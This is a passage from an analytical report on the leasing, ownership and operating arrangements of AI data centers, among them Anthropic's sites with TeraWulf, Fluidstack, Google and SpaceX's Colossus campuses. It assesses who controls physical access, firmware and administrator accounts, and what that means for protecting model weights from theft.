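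Google's role could complicate this. Anthropic might fill its halls with Google's TPUs, and if a guarantee let Google take over a lease when Anthropic stopped paying, Google, a competitor, could become the tenant of a building full of Anthropic's machines. Neither the choice of chips nor the terms of any guarantee are public.

Macquarie and GIC are funding data centers that their new company, Theseus Infrastructure, will both lease to Anthropic and operate, according to Macquarie (2026). The landlord's staff will therefore probably work around the machines at these sites too.

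### A neocloud as the tenant

Anthropic also uses halls that another company leases. In April 2026 it agreed to rent Nvidia chips from CoreWeave in US data centers under a multiyear contract worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The companies have not said which buildings Anthropic will use, so the Applied Digital lease is only an example of the terms a lab in this position might inherit.

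In such a building, the landlord's guards and technicians would have access, as would CoreWeave's technicians and contractors. The lease also lets CoreWeave's customers install and maintain their own equipment in the halls without the landlord's consent. A lab could use this right to place its own servers there, but so could another customer, whose staff would then be working near the lab's racks. The lab's own employees could enter only by arrangement with CoreWeave.

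The lab would also have no direct claim against the landlord, because the Applied Digital lease gives rights to CoreWeave alone. If a guard let a thief in, the lab would have to pursue CoreWeave, and CoreWeave would have to pursue the landlord. The lease caps the landlord's liability at an amount Applied Digital redacted, and it excludes lost profits and lost business, which would probably be most of the cost of a stolen model.

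TeraWulf has leased space to a neocloud as well as to a lab. In August 2025 it signed two leases with the neocloud Fluidstack for more than 200 megawatts at its Lake Mariner campus in New York, according to TeraWulf (2025). TeraWulf's staff presumably do much the same work there as they will do in Kentucky. A lab that moves from a neocloud's hall to one it leases itself can replace the staff who run the machines, but it still has to rely on the landlord's staff to run the building.

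Some deals involve a longer chain of companies. Anthropic has signed a $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda for computing at a site in Nueces County, Texas, according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is developing the data center. Nvidia will hold the lease for 15 years and buy the chips, and Lambda will install them.

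| Arrangement | Whose staff would regularly enter | Which of them the lab employs or has a contract with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leases from TeraWulf in Hawesville | TeraWulf (about 95 people) and Anthropic (perhaps as many) | Both |
| A lab rents from CoreWeave in Applied Digital's building | The landlord, CoreWeave and possibly other CoreWeave customers (numbers not public) | CoreWeave |
| Anthropic rents from Lambda in Nueces County | Probably Hut 8 and Lambda, possibly Nvidia | Lambda |

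In the second and third arrangements, the lab depends on its provider to negotiate the rules for the building. The lab has the most influence if it commits to the capacity before the provider signs the lease. CoreWeave can extend its Applied Digital lease three times, for five years each, so a lab that arrives later may have to accept whatever Schedule N already contains.

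## Build-to-suit sites and powered shells

Under the Applied Digital lease, the landlord finishes CoreWeave's halls and then maintains their cooling and power, so its technicians keep working near the servers. A tenant that wants fewer of the landlord's staff on site can lease a building with an unfinished interior or have one designed for it. How much control it gains depends on who installs and runs the building's systems.

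### How much the landlord installs

A powered shell is a building that the landlord delivers with the structure complete, electricity at the site and fiber-optic cables within reach. The tenant installs the generators, cooling and the batteries that keep servers running through a power cut, according to Netzer (2025), writing for the market research firm datacenterHawk. In a finished or "turnkey" hall, the landlord has already installed this equipment. The landlord Digital Realty charged an average of $24 a square foot for powered shells and $163 for turnkey halls, according to an older Data Center Frontier article, *New Real Estate Strategies Help Cloud Builders Grow Faster*. The installed equipment probably accounts for much of the difference.

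In a build-to-suit project, a developer builds to one tenant's specification and leases the result to that tenant. The landlord may provide only a shell that the tenant fits out, or a complete campus where the landlord's technicians run all the building equipment.

| | Finished hall | Powered shell | Build-to-suit campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the design | Landlord | Landlord for the structure, tenant for the inside | Tenant |
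| Who installs cooling and electrical systems | Landlord | Tenant | Either, depending on the contract |
| Who runs them | Landlord | Tenant or its contractor | Either, depending on the contract |
| Who runs the doors and cameras | Landlord | Usually the tenant, if it has the whole building | Either, depending on the contract |

Names such as "shell and core" are too imprecise to rely on. The law firm BCLP's *Structuring shell and core data centre developments* lists the resilience of the cooling plant among the things the developer's agreement should specify, so a "shell and core" building may come with cooling that the landlord installed. According to BCLP's *Data Center Tenancy Agreements* (2026), a detailed fit-out guide typically marks where the developer's work ends and the tenant's begins. A lab would need that fit-out guide to know whose technicians have a reason to enter the building.

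Bishop and Kuschel (2026), in *Data Center Lease Considerations*, describe three ways to divide the maintenance:

- The landlord maintains everything except the tenant's own property. This suits a tenant that has never run a data center.
- The landlord maintains the structure, the building systems and the common areas, while the tenant maintains the space it leases.
- The tenant does nearly everything. Some tenants choose this because they want to keep the landlord out once the shell is built.

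The lease alone may not show who runs the site. Bishop and Kuschel note that a tenant responsible for maintenance sometimes hires the landlord's affiliate, under a separate contract, to handle daily operations. The two lawyers advise tenants to negotiate, before signing, the right to replace the operator, partly because a new landlord might be less experienced. A landlord that earns money from the service may resist.

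Taking over the maintenance has drawbacks too. Electricians and coolant technicians still have to enter the hall, and the lab has to find, vet and supervise them. If it hires the same local contractors that the landlord would have used, it gains the right to dismiss them, but much the same people have access. Bishop and Kuschel warn that a tenant with nearly full control may also have to put the building on its own balance sheet, depending on the length of the lease. A lab that rents to avoid this has a financial reason to leave some control with the landlord.

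### What a sole tenant can settle before construction

A tenant that leases a whole building doesn't share its corridors with other tenants' technicians, and no competitor can move into the next suite. If it signs before construction, it can also influence the building's design.

BCLP's guide lists the performance of the structure and outer envelope among the terms the developer's agreement should specify. A lab can ask for solid walls that run from the floor slab to the roof, so that nobody can climb over them through the ceiling space. Strengthening a wall later may mean drilling and welding beside running servers, and the existing foundations may not carry the extra weight.

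**Shielding.** A lab that expects attacks by states may want to line its data hall with metal to contain the electromagnetic signals that servers give off. The lining has to be continuous to work well, so the doors need special seals and every pipe and cable that passes through needs treatment. To install the lining in a finished hall, the lab would probably have to remove the racks first.

The tenant can decide the number of doors, where it inspects deliveries, and where cables enter. BCLP's guide specifically mentions secure fiber entry. Fewer cables leaving the building means fewer places to watch for stolen data. The tenant can also have pumps and electrical equipment put in a gallery outside the hall, so that the people who service them rarely need to go in. This separation works less well with liquid cooling.

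Cameras and key-card systems are much easier to replace than walls, but it is harder to settle who owns the system and its recordings. A landlord that monitors several buildings from one control room won't want to hand over part of that system once it is running, so the tenant is better off having its own from the start.

A build-to-suit design also has to be kept secret, yet the developer, its architects and many of its subcontractors will have drawings that show the walls, alarms and cable routes. Bishop and Kuschel say that, for security reasons, some tenants want the landlord to have little part in planning the interior, which is easier with a shell because the tenant draws up those plans itself. But a shell tenant has to accept the landlord's walls instead of specifying its own, as a build-to-suit tenant can.

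Some tenants also want to stay anonymous. In May 2026 the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for a campus in Nueces County, Texas, but described the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The tenant was probably Nvidia, which holds the lease in Anthropic's deal with Lambda in the same county.

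These specifications help only if the builder follows them. The best time to check is while the walls are still open, because a gap or a hidden device behind finished concrete is hard to find. The lab therefore needs the right to inspect during construction, and its own people who know what to look for.

### Who owns the building and who owns the servers

A 2026 tax agreement between Haskell County, Texas, and Haskell DC Owner shows how a developer can separate these two kinds of ownership. Haskell DC Owner receives its legal notices through Crusoe. The agreement covers about 2,042 acres and up to seven phases of construction, the first costing around $1 billion.

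The parties left the ownership structure open. Haskell DC Owner or an affiliate may own and operate everything, or it may own and operate the buildings while its tenants "equip, own and operate" what is inside them. It may also choose any other split among several owners. It may transfer part of the agreement to a new owner without the county's consent if it gives 30 days' notice and the new owner joins the agreement.

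Tax terms mark the line between the landlord's property and the tenant's. "Improvements" are the buildings and fixtures, while "business personal property" covers servers, racks, backup generators and other machinery that is not fixed in place. A tenant could therefore own the generators as well as the computers. The distinction also matters to lenders, and Miller Thomson's *Between dirt and data centres* highlights tenant-installed equipment as an issue for those taking security over a powered shell.

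Each owner has to keep separate tax accounts in its own name for each phase with the county's appraisal district. These records could help a lab or a spy confirm who owns the machines the lab rents. They don't show who holds the administrator accounts, since a server's owner may have hired someone else to run it.

The agreement also lets county representatives inspect the buildings after ten business days' notice, accompanied by someone from the company and subject to its security rules. Once site work starts, the developer will pay up to $700,000 toward four more sheriff's deputies, $300,000 for their vehicles and $500,000 for a radio tower. In a rural county, the armed response to a break-in may depend on a few deputies, so the developer has a reason to help pay for them.

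### Theseus Infrastructure

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds managed by Macquarie will own it together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie says the partners will look for sites together, first in the United States, and build each one to support Anthropic's needs. Anthropic therefore seems to be involved early enough to specify walls and entry points.

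The announcement doesn't explain what "operate" includes. Theseus may run the power, cooling and security, as the landlord does in a finished hall, or it may only manage the property while Anthropic's contractors do the maintenance. Theseus probably doesn't run the servers, since the announcement is about data center infrastructure and doesn't mention servers or chips. Most likely, Anthropic controls the management plane and installs firmware, while Theseus controls much of the physical access.

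That reading fits the first of Bishop and Kuschel's three models. If it is correct, Anthropic would want the right to replace Theseus as operator but might struggle to get it, because the investors are paying for a business that includes operating the sites.

The partners gave no figures for money or electricity, and no sites or dates, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, pointed out. Several matters that affect control are also undisclosed:

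- who will employ the guards and own the cameras
- whether Theseus may bring in other tenants. Dina describes the sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone, but the announcement calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which normally means the main one.
- who supplies the rest of the equity. Macquarie's funds and GIC will provide the majority for each project, which leaves room for Anthropic or another investor to own a share of individual sites.
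- what happens if the owners sell Theseus or if it fails
- what the owners themselves may inspect

The last of these matters slightly more than usual because GIC invests for a state. An investor normally receives financial reports and perhaps a board seat, neither of which gives it physical access to the building. A lab trying to keep out foreign intelligence services would still want to prevent its landlord's shareholders from seeing building plans and security arrangements.

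### The chain of leases at Somerset

Much more is public about the Lake Mariner campus in Somerset, New York, where TeraWulf is building data centers at a former coal plant on Lake Ontario. Fluidstack is a tenant there. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), a contract between Fluidstack, Google and the building's owner, sets out the whole chain of leases, all dated August 13, 2025.

| Company | Role | What it holds |
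|---|---|---|
| Somerset Operating Company | Landowner | About 621 acres |
| Terawulf Brookings | Tenant | A lease of about 43.5 of those acres |
| Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary | Subtenant | A sublease of about 43.5 acres, and the building on them |
| Fluidstack | Tenant of the building | A ten-year data center lease |
| Fluidstack's large customers, probably including Anthropic | Customers | Contracts for space and managed services |
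| Google | Guarantor | The option to take Fluidstack's place |

According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026), the AI chips belong to another company, AI XPV Platform, which was set up to buy Google's TPUs with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic. One building was running in August 2026, with 42 megawatts for the computers. Epoch AI expected three buildings and 378 megawatts by early 2027.

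Fluidstack rents a finished building here. Its leases include the equipment and fixtures as well as the structure, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025). TeraWulf left the text of those leases out of its public filings, so outsiders can't tell who runs the cooling, doors and cameras. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays Fluidstack for deployment and operating services as well as for space. Fluidstack's staff therefore probably handle the machines and may hold some administrator accounts.

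Normally, if a company in the middle of such a chain loses its lease, the companies below it can lose theirs. A separate agreement protects Fluidstack against this. If Terawulf Brookings or Akela defaults, Fluidstack gets notice, can fix the default itself, and can stay in the building on the terms of its own lease. Anthropic is not a party to that agreement, and its position depends on Fluidstack keeping the lease.

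### How Google can become the tenant

Google guaranteed Fluidstack's rent in return for the right to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each. The guarantee for each building takes effect when Fluidstack's lease on it begins. TeraWulf delivered the first Fluidstack building in early July 2026, which brought $600 million of Google's guarantee into effect, according to StatementDog's *TeraWulf Inc. (WULF) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), an earnings call transcript.

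The recognition agreement covers what happens if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on the rent:

1. Akela notifies Google immediately, and Google has 30 days to confirm what happened.
2. Google can then pay a termination fee and let the lease end, or pay the overdue rent and become the tenant itself.
3. If Google takes the lease, the three companies have 15 days to sign a transfer. If they don't sign, the agreement treats them as having signed.

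Google often won't have a choice at the second step. During the first six years, it must take over the lease if the installed machines can use at least half of an agreed amount of power. If Google doesn't reply within the 30 days, the takeover goes ahead. In a full building, Fluidstack could therefore stop being the tenant in about six weeks, even if Google didn't want the lease.

If Fluidstack has missed its rent but is still solvent, Google can also pay the rent and let it stay. Google can end this arrangement at any time, and would then again have to choose between taking the lease and paying the fee. Meanwhile, Fluidstack would be running a lab's machines in a building it kept only because Google was paying, so it would find it hard to refuse Google's requests.

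If Google pays the termination fee, it receives a share of Akela, the company that owns the building, in proportion to what the project cost. Google may also take over the lease after a breach unrelated to rent, because Akela has to give Google 30 days' notice if it plans to end the lease over such a breach.

Even if Anthropic paid every bill on time and no one breached its security, a competitor could become the tenant of the building where Anthropic's models run.

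The takeover would affect physical, firmware and administrative control differently. Google would gain physical control of the leased space, including the right to set the rules there. It already influences the TPUs' firmware because it designs the chips. The lease doesn't cover the passwords for the management plane, and Anthropic might keep any accounts it already has. But if Fluidstack's administrators ran part of the cluster, someone would have to replace them, and Google would be an obvious candidate because it knows the hardware and would control the building.

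The takeover right may add less danger for Anthropic than this suggests, because Google already runs Anthropic's models in its own data centers, where it controls the building, the firmware and the management plane. Google's security may also be better than Fluidstack's. The right would matter more to a lab that chose a neocloud specifically to keep its weights away from Google.

### Twelve months under Google's rules

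If Google takes over the lease, it must offer Fluidstack's large customers a transition period in which they can keep using the space for 12 months or until the lease's initial term ends, whichever comes first. Only customers whose contracts with Fluidstack require at least 200 megawatts and who still have equipment in the building qualify.

The customer must first sign an agreement with Google on rent and other terms. Google must offer commercially reasonable terms and cannot charge for space if a third party already pays Google rent for it. Google must also keep liens off the customer's equipment and, after reasonable notice, let the customer's staff in to remove it. The customer must follow Google's reasonable policies, including its security policy, and give Google's representatives a reasonable opportunity "to be present at all times".

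For a lab, the main difference is that its own technicians would work where a competitor's staff could see which racks they repair and how the lab lays out its cluster. Google would be liable for loss or damage that its staff cause to the customer's equipment, but copying the weights would not damage a server. The agreement has no specific term on customers' data.

The lab may not be the party that negotiates. The agreement defines a large customer as the company with the Fluidstack contract or, if that company doesn't own the equipment, the company that does. Anthropic rents its racks, so on one reading the transition right belongs to AI XPV Platform, a financing company with no reason to care about security beyond the value of its collateral.

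A lab in this position could move its weights much faster than its machines. Finding another building with 200 megawatts to spare might take longer than the transition period, but if the lab still had login access, it could stop its jobs and erase the disks within hours or days. It would then lose computing capacity that its business depends on, so it would more likely sign Google's terms and keep working. Any encryption with its own keys would therefore have to be in place before the default.

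Other companies also have such rights. TeraWulf disclosed two further agreements with unnamed "providers", which cover property on the site and in some circumstances let the providers take over the Fluidstack leases. If Anthropic stops paying for its TPUs, Broadcom can take over the equipment lease or arrange a sale of the racks, according to Epoch AI. Google could also buy equipment that certain other companies keep in the building, and would then have four months of access to the halls to remove it.

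A customer might not learn about these rights from its provider. The parties to the recognition agreement treat its existence and terms as confidential, with exceptions for legal disclosures. TeraWulf published a version because it is publicly traded. A privately owned landlord such as Theseus may never have to publish anything similar, although Anthropic's filings could reveal some of the terms.

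### Takeover rights at other sites

Google had guaranteed about $44 billion of rent by August 2026, according to Dina, and similar contracts cover other Fluidstack sites. One of them, available in the contract database Law Insider, covers a property of about 250 acres in Mitchell County, Texas. In it, Google again sought an option connected with Fluidstack's lease.

A second version of TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), for a site in Abernathy, Texas, adds a step. If Fluidstack fails there, the landlord and Google first have 90 days to agree on a new tenant, which must sign any agreements with Google that Google considers necessary. Fluidstack's customers have no vote under this clause, so a lab could get a new operator that it had never assessed and that Google had helped choose.

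Ownership of the landlord at Abernathy, a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack, may also change. In July 2026 TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% share to investors led by Fluidstack, according to TeraWulf (2026). Fluidstack would then be the tenant and also lead the group that owns the landlord. A lab would have fewer companies between it and the building, but Fluidstack's insolvency could disrupt both the lease and the landlord.

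In the same announcement, TeraWulf presented Anthropic's lease in Hawesville, a purpose-built campus with 401 megawatts for computers, and stressed the value of keeping "operational control" of its campuses. A landlord may therefore intend to run a site even when it is designed for one tenant.

*TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Google had guaranteed Anthropic's rent at Hawesville too. A takeover there, if the guarantee allows one, would probably require Anthropic itself to default, whereas at Somerset, Anthropic also has to worry about Fluidstack's finances.

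A lab that rents through a neocloud could reduce this risk by asking for the terms Google obtained: a direct agreement with the landlord, early notice of missed rent, and the first right to take over the lease. Google could insist on these terms because its credit supported the loans. A lab has the best chance of getting them before the guarantor and lenders sign, while the project still depends on the lab's business.

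## Campuses that an AI developer runs itself

A lab that owns its building and chips, and runs both with its own staff, doesn't have to negotiate physical access or takeover rights with a landlord or neocloud. xAI came close to this at Colossus 1, the Memphis data center where it started running its own Nvidia GPUs in 2024 for its model Grok.

xAI at first rented the building, a former Electrolux appliance factory, from the property firm Phoenix Investors. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, bought the factory through an affiliate for $185 million, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the data center cost $12.9 billion, and the purchase price is about 1.4% of that. A lab that can afford the chips can therefore usually afford to buy the building, if the landlord will sell.

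### What moves to the developer

On a campus it runs itself, the developer decides who gets a key card, who escorts visitors and how long to keep camera recordings. In a leased hall, the tenant can negotiate these rules, but the landlord's staff apply them. A developer that moves into an existing building inherits its layout. The Memphis factory that xAI moved into has seven loading docks, nine drive-through doors for vehicles and 62 truck wells, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. xAI may have sealed some of these, but a purpose-built data center would need far fewer.

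The developer chooses who opens the servers for repairs. It can employ the technicians itself, forbid anyone to work alone on an open machine, and shred failed disks on site instead of sending them back to the manufacturer. These precautions cost money, and a neocloud that competes on price has less reason to pay for them than the developer whose model is on the disks.

**Administrator accounts.** The developer's engineers hold the BMC passwords, write the system images that servers start from, and run the storage, the identity system and the logs. An outside company can't reinstall a server or attach a volume of checkpoints unless the developer gives it an account. But if employees sign in through a cloud company's identity service, that service is part of the management plane. An intruder who could forge logins to it, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's email customers, might reach the campus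 without attacking it directly.

The developer chooses which firmware version to install and when. It can try an update on a few racks first, compare installed firmware with a reference copy, and refuse an update it doesn't trust. It can also postpone an urgent fix to avoid interrupting a training run, since updates usually require a restart.

The developer can also inspect hardware before using it, but a fast buildout leaves little time for this. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 grew from 25,000 GPUs on August 11, 2024 to 100,000 on September 2. That is an average of about 3,400 GPUs a day, or more than 400 eight-GPU servers, although xAI may have installed some of them earlier. Opening and examining every server at that pace would have taken a very large team.

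### What stays with other companies

The chipmaker signs the firmware under every arrangement, and a developer's influence over the chipmaker depends partly on their relationship. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, discloses that the company buys all its GPUs by purchase order and has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. This gives SpaceX less opportunity to ask, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend, for security features while a chip is still being designed. SpaceX plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab, but it expects to keep buying a significant share of its hardware from others.

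Suppliers' engineers also get involved when the developer can't diagnose a fault. They may visit the site, ask for diagnostic files or take the faulty part away. The developer can supervise visitors and check files before sending them, but it has much less control over a part once it leaves the site.

Construction crews can be on site for years. Work at Colossus 1 began in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose satellite images show builders still adding cooling towers and a third electrical substation in autumn 2025. Epoch estimates that removing some chillers that September cut the site's working capacity by about a quarter until November. Construction may not be finished, since SpaceX filed for permits for $300 million of work at Colossus as Anthropic's use was about to grow, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX files $300M worth of permits for Colossus*. The developer can fence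 off the running halls, but the builders need to work on the power and cooling systems that serve those halls.

Guards may work for a security company, which hires and vets them while the developer writes the rules. SpaceX describes its Memphis campuses without saying who guards them.

SpaceX has reduced its dependence on the electricity grid more than most developers have. Colossus 1 buys grid power when it is available and otherwise uses its own gas turbines and batteries. Colossus 2, which is larger, can run entirely on its own gas plant. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy more turbines for about $2 billion, and the seller agreed to help support them. SpaceX has therefore replaced some of its reliance on a utility with reliance on the seller's technicians. It also depends on outside telecom companies, which serve its competitors too.

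Two other disclosures complicate the idea that SpaceX controls everything its models run on. The prospectus claims "full ownership of training infrastructure", but it also reveals that:

- SpaceX rents part of its AI computing from outside cloud providers, under multiyear commitments that it can't cancel. Copies of Grok's weights may therefore be on machines that other companies run.
- In April 2026 it signed a five-year lease worth about $6.6 billion for AI hardware with Valor, an investment firm whose chief executive sits on SpaceX's board. The prospectus calls the deal a sale and leaseback, which means that SpaceX sells the equipment and rents it back.

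Owning the hardware doesn't by itself give Valor remote or physical access to it, but Valor's rights if SpaceX stopped paying would depend on the lease. The note that discloses the lease doesn't identify the site.

### Anthropic moves into Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic was to get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. It needed the capacity urgently because, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for tenfold annual growth but revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold rate in the first quarter.

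Epoch AI estimates that the site has 340 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to 276,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The site has about 230,000 GPUs: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer B200s. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the user, and assumes that Anthropic started work there around June 1.

The companies did not disclose terms when they announced the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Two weeks later, SpaceX reported in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion.

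The agreement covers about 325,000 GPUs across both campuses, so roughly 100,000 of them are probably at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists two users there besides Anthropic: SpaceX's own AI business and Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. In June, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the site and held an option to buy Cursor.

xAI's engineers have no obvious reason to log in to machines at Colossus 1 if Anthropic is using all of them, and an unexpected login would stand out. At Colossus 2 they work on the same campus every day. How well SpaceX separates the users there depends on whether they share storage, management networks and technicians, none of which is public.

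### Ninety days' notice

According to the original prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. On May 28, Elon Musk described the deal on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He also said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". The June amendment added that this right to end the agreement applies only after the first three months.

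The amended wording mostly reconciles Musk's account with the filing, because three months followed by 90 days' notice makes about 180 days, although *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a financial commentary by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the two as unreconciled. If the three months began when the companies signed on May 3, the earliest exit was in early November 2026, and either side now needs to give only 90 days' notice.

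Ninety days is plenty of time for Anthropic to copy its weights elsewhere, but making sure that no copy remains is harder. The service includes storage that can hold exabytes, and SpaceX presumably runs the systems underneath it. According to the prospectus, the deal lets SpaceX take capacity back for its own projects, so the next user of a server that held Claude's weights could be the team that trains Grok. A neocloud preparing a server for a new customer has no use for whatever the last customer left behind, but SpaceX might have a use for Claude's weights. Anthropic would therefore want to erase the disks itself, or keep its own encryption keys and destroy them.

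Anthropic also took on a security risk, because xAI, a competitor, had been running its software on the machines, some of them for almost two years. An intruder who tampered with the firmware during that time could still have had access when Anthropic took over. With only weeks between signing and use, Anthropic could hardly have inspected 220,000 GPUs by hand, so it must have relied on automated checks, SpaceX's assurances or both.

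The contract's short term also weakens Anthropic's position in any dispute over access. If SpaceX's staff asked to log in to fix a fault, Anthropic could refuse, but SpaceX could withdraw more than 300 megawatts within three months. Anthropic should have better alternatives in 2027, when Cape Fear Advisors expects it to receive the first gigawatt of AMD-based capacity and TeraWulf's site in Kentucky.

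### What SpaceX discloses about control

SpaceX's summary of the agreement covers the price, the term, the hardware, the right to end the agreement, and the customer's continued ownership of its content, models and related data. It doesn't cover who may enter the halls, hold the administrator accounts, update the firmware or repair the servers. Owning the weights gives Anthropic a legal claim against anyone who copies them, but it doesn't prevent copying. AWS, by comparison, makes a public promise about what its staff can reach.

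The contract itself might settle these questions, but published accounts of the deal, including Cape Fear Advisors', rely on SpaceX's summary of it. On May 29 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A company can normally keep an ordinary business contract private unless its business depends substantially on that contract. Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year would equal about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Even a published version might hide the security terms, as Applied Digital's lease does.

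The prospectus lists model weights among the assets that attackers might compromise and warns that intruders have sometimes gotten into SpaceX's systems or those of its suppliers. Such warnings are standard in prospectuses and don't establish that anyone has stolen a model. The prospectus also says that SpaceX's classified government work requires security clearances and that its government contracts impose NIST rules for protecting information. It doesn't say that the Memphis data centers follow those rules when they run a commercial customer's model.

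SpaceX says that it owns and operates the clusters, and it calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements". Both suggest that its staff still run the machines. On that reading, control of Colossus 1 looks like this:

| | For Grok, before the deal | For Claude, since the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Phoenix Investors owned it and xAI ran it | SpaceX owns it and probably runs it |
| Doors and repairs | xAI | Probably SpaceX |
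| Firmware | xAI installed it, and suppliers signed it | SpaceX probably installs it, and suppliers sign it |
| Administrator accounts for the machines | xAI | Probably SpaceX, perhaps with some shared with Anthropic |
| The model's own software and accounts | xAI | Anthropic |

The building changed little, but the lab that once ran it for itself now runs it for a customer that is also a competitor. Whether a campus counts as self-operated depends on whose model is running there. Colossus 2 is both self-operated and run for a competitor, because it runs both Grok and Claude.

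SpaceX has a strong commercial reason to protect Claude's weights. It would risk $15 billion a year if it let them leak, and it wants to sell computing to others, including Google, which has agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026, according to Bavto (2026). But SpaceX's prospectus also names Anthropic among its main competitors in AI, and a bribed employee wouldn't consider the company's revenue. Contract terms and technical limits on staff would address that risk better than SpaceX's incentives do, but they aren't public.

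### Whether a lab would do better than a specialist

If thieves copy a lab's model, the lab bears most of the loss, and AWS's standard agreement and Applied Digital's lease both exclude the kind of damages that would matter most. A lab that runs a campus only for itself can restrict outgoing traffic without upsetting other customers, and it doesn't have to clean servers for the next customer.

Specialists have also made mistakes that a careful lab could avoid. For example, SemiAnalysis found old flaws at neoclouds, and Microsoft used escorts who couldn't judge the commands they typed.

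The argument for using specialists is that a lab would struggle to copy their engineering. AWS says its Nitro system keeps its own administrators from logging in to servers, and it spread the cost of designing Nitro over a huge number of customers. A lab that buys ordinary servers starts without that protection, so its own administrators can probably read the weights in a server's main memory. Building something equivalent would take years, and few people can do it. SpaceX reported in its prospectus that a tight labor market has hurt its recruitment, particularly in AI, though companies word such warnings broadly.

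Fast construction is also a problem because it leaves less time to strengthen walls, vet contractors and test the management network. SpaceX says it brought the first part of Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. These build times don't prove that security was poor. A lab racing its competitors will feel more pressure to build quickly than a landlord with a signed 20-year lease.

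A lab that runs its own site also has more kinds of insiders on its staff: researchers who can load the weights, technicians with badges, and engineers with BMC passwords. It can forbid anyone to hold more than one of these kinds of access, but its executives can relax the rule. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk was expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing, so other shareholders couldn't force the company to keep such a rule. If an outside company operates the site, a thief who needs both a researcher's access and an operator's has to recruit people from two companies.

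On this evidence, a lab opening its first campus would probably protect its weights less well than AWS does but better than the weaker neoclouds in SemiAnalysis's tests. The comparison with AWS is less certain because it depends partly on AWS's own account of Nitro. Evidence about the labs is thinner still, because SemiAnalysis did not test their campuses and a company that runs a campus only for its own models has no customer asking for an audit. SpaceX now has outside customers, so Anthropic and Google can ask it for one.

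## Government-owned, contractor-operated sites

When a lab runs a campus only for its own models, no outsider has a duty to check its guards and administrators. The US government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, and the secrets inside them, but hires companies or universities to run the sites. This arrangement, usually called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO), provides decades of evidence about how well a state can protect information that foreign governments want while a contractor's employees handle it every day.

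### How the contract divides control

The Energy Department hires contractors to run its weapons sites under management and operating contracts. *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, defines these as contracts to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled establishment for research, development, special production or testing. The establishment must be "wholly or principally devoted" to one or more of the agency's major programs, and only the head of the agency can authorize the contract. The Defense Department also owns plants that contractors run, but *Subpart 217.6* of its own purchasing rules, the DFARS, excludes it from using management and operating contracts, so it has to use other kinds.

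The contractor employs nearly everyone on site, including the scientists, technicians and computer administrators. The regulation bars contractors from exercising police powers for the government except when guarding a site, so the guards can be contractors too. The government writes the security orders, investigates people before granting them clearances, and sends inspectors.

| | Contractor | Government |
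|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Issues badges, escorts visitors and often employs the guards | Owns the site and decides who gets a clearance |
| Firmware | Installs it | Sets security requirements, while suppliers sign the code |
| Administrator accounts | Holds them | Approves classified systems and inspects them |
| The secrets | Uses them for the government's work | Owns them |
| Dismissal | Can fire its own staff | Can revoke anyone's clearance or replace the contractor |

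The government has little hands-on control at these sites. A contractor's administrator can read what is on a server, just as a cloud company's can. But while a lab that rents from a neocloud may not know who the administrator is, the government has investigated the contractor's administrator. It can also end that person's access by revoking their clearance, even if the employer objects.

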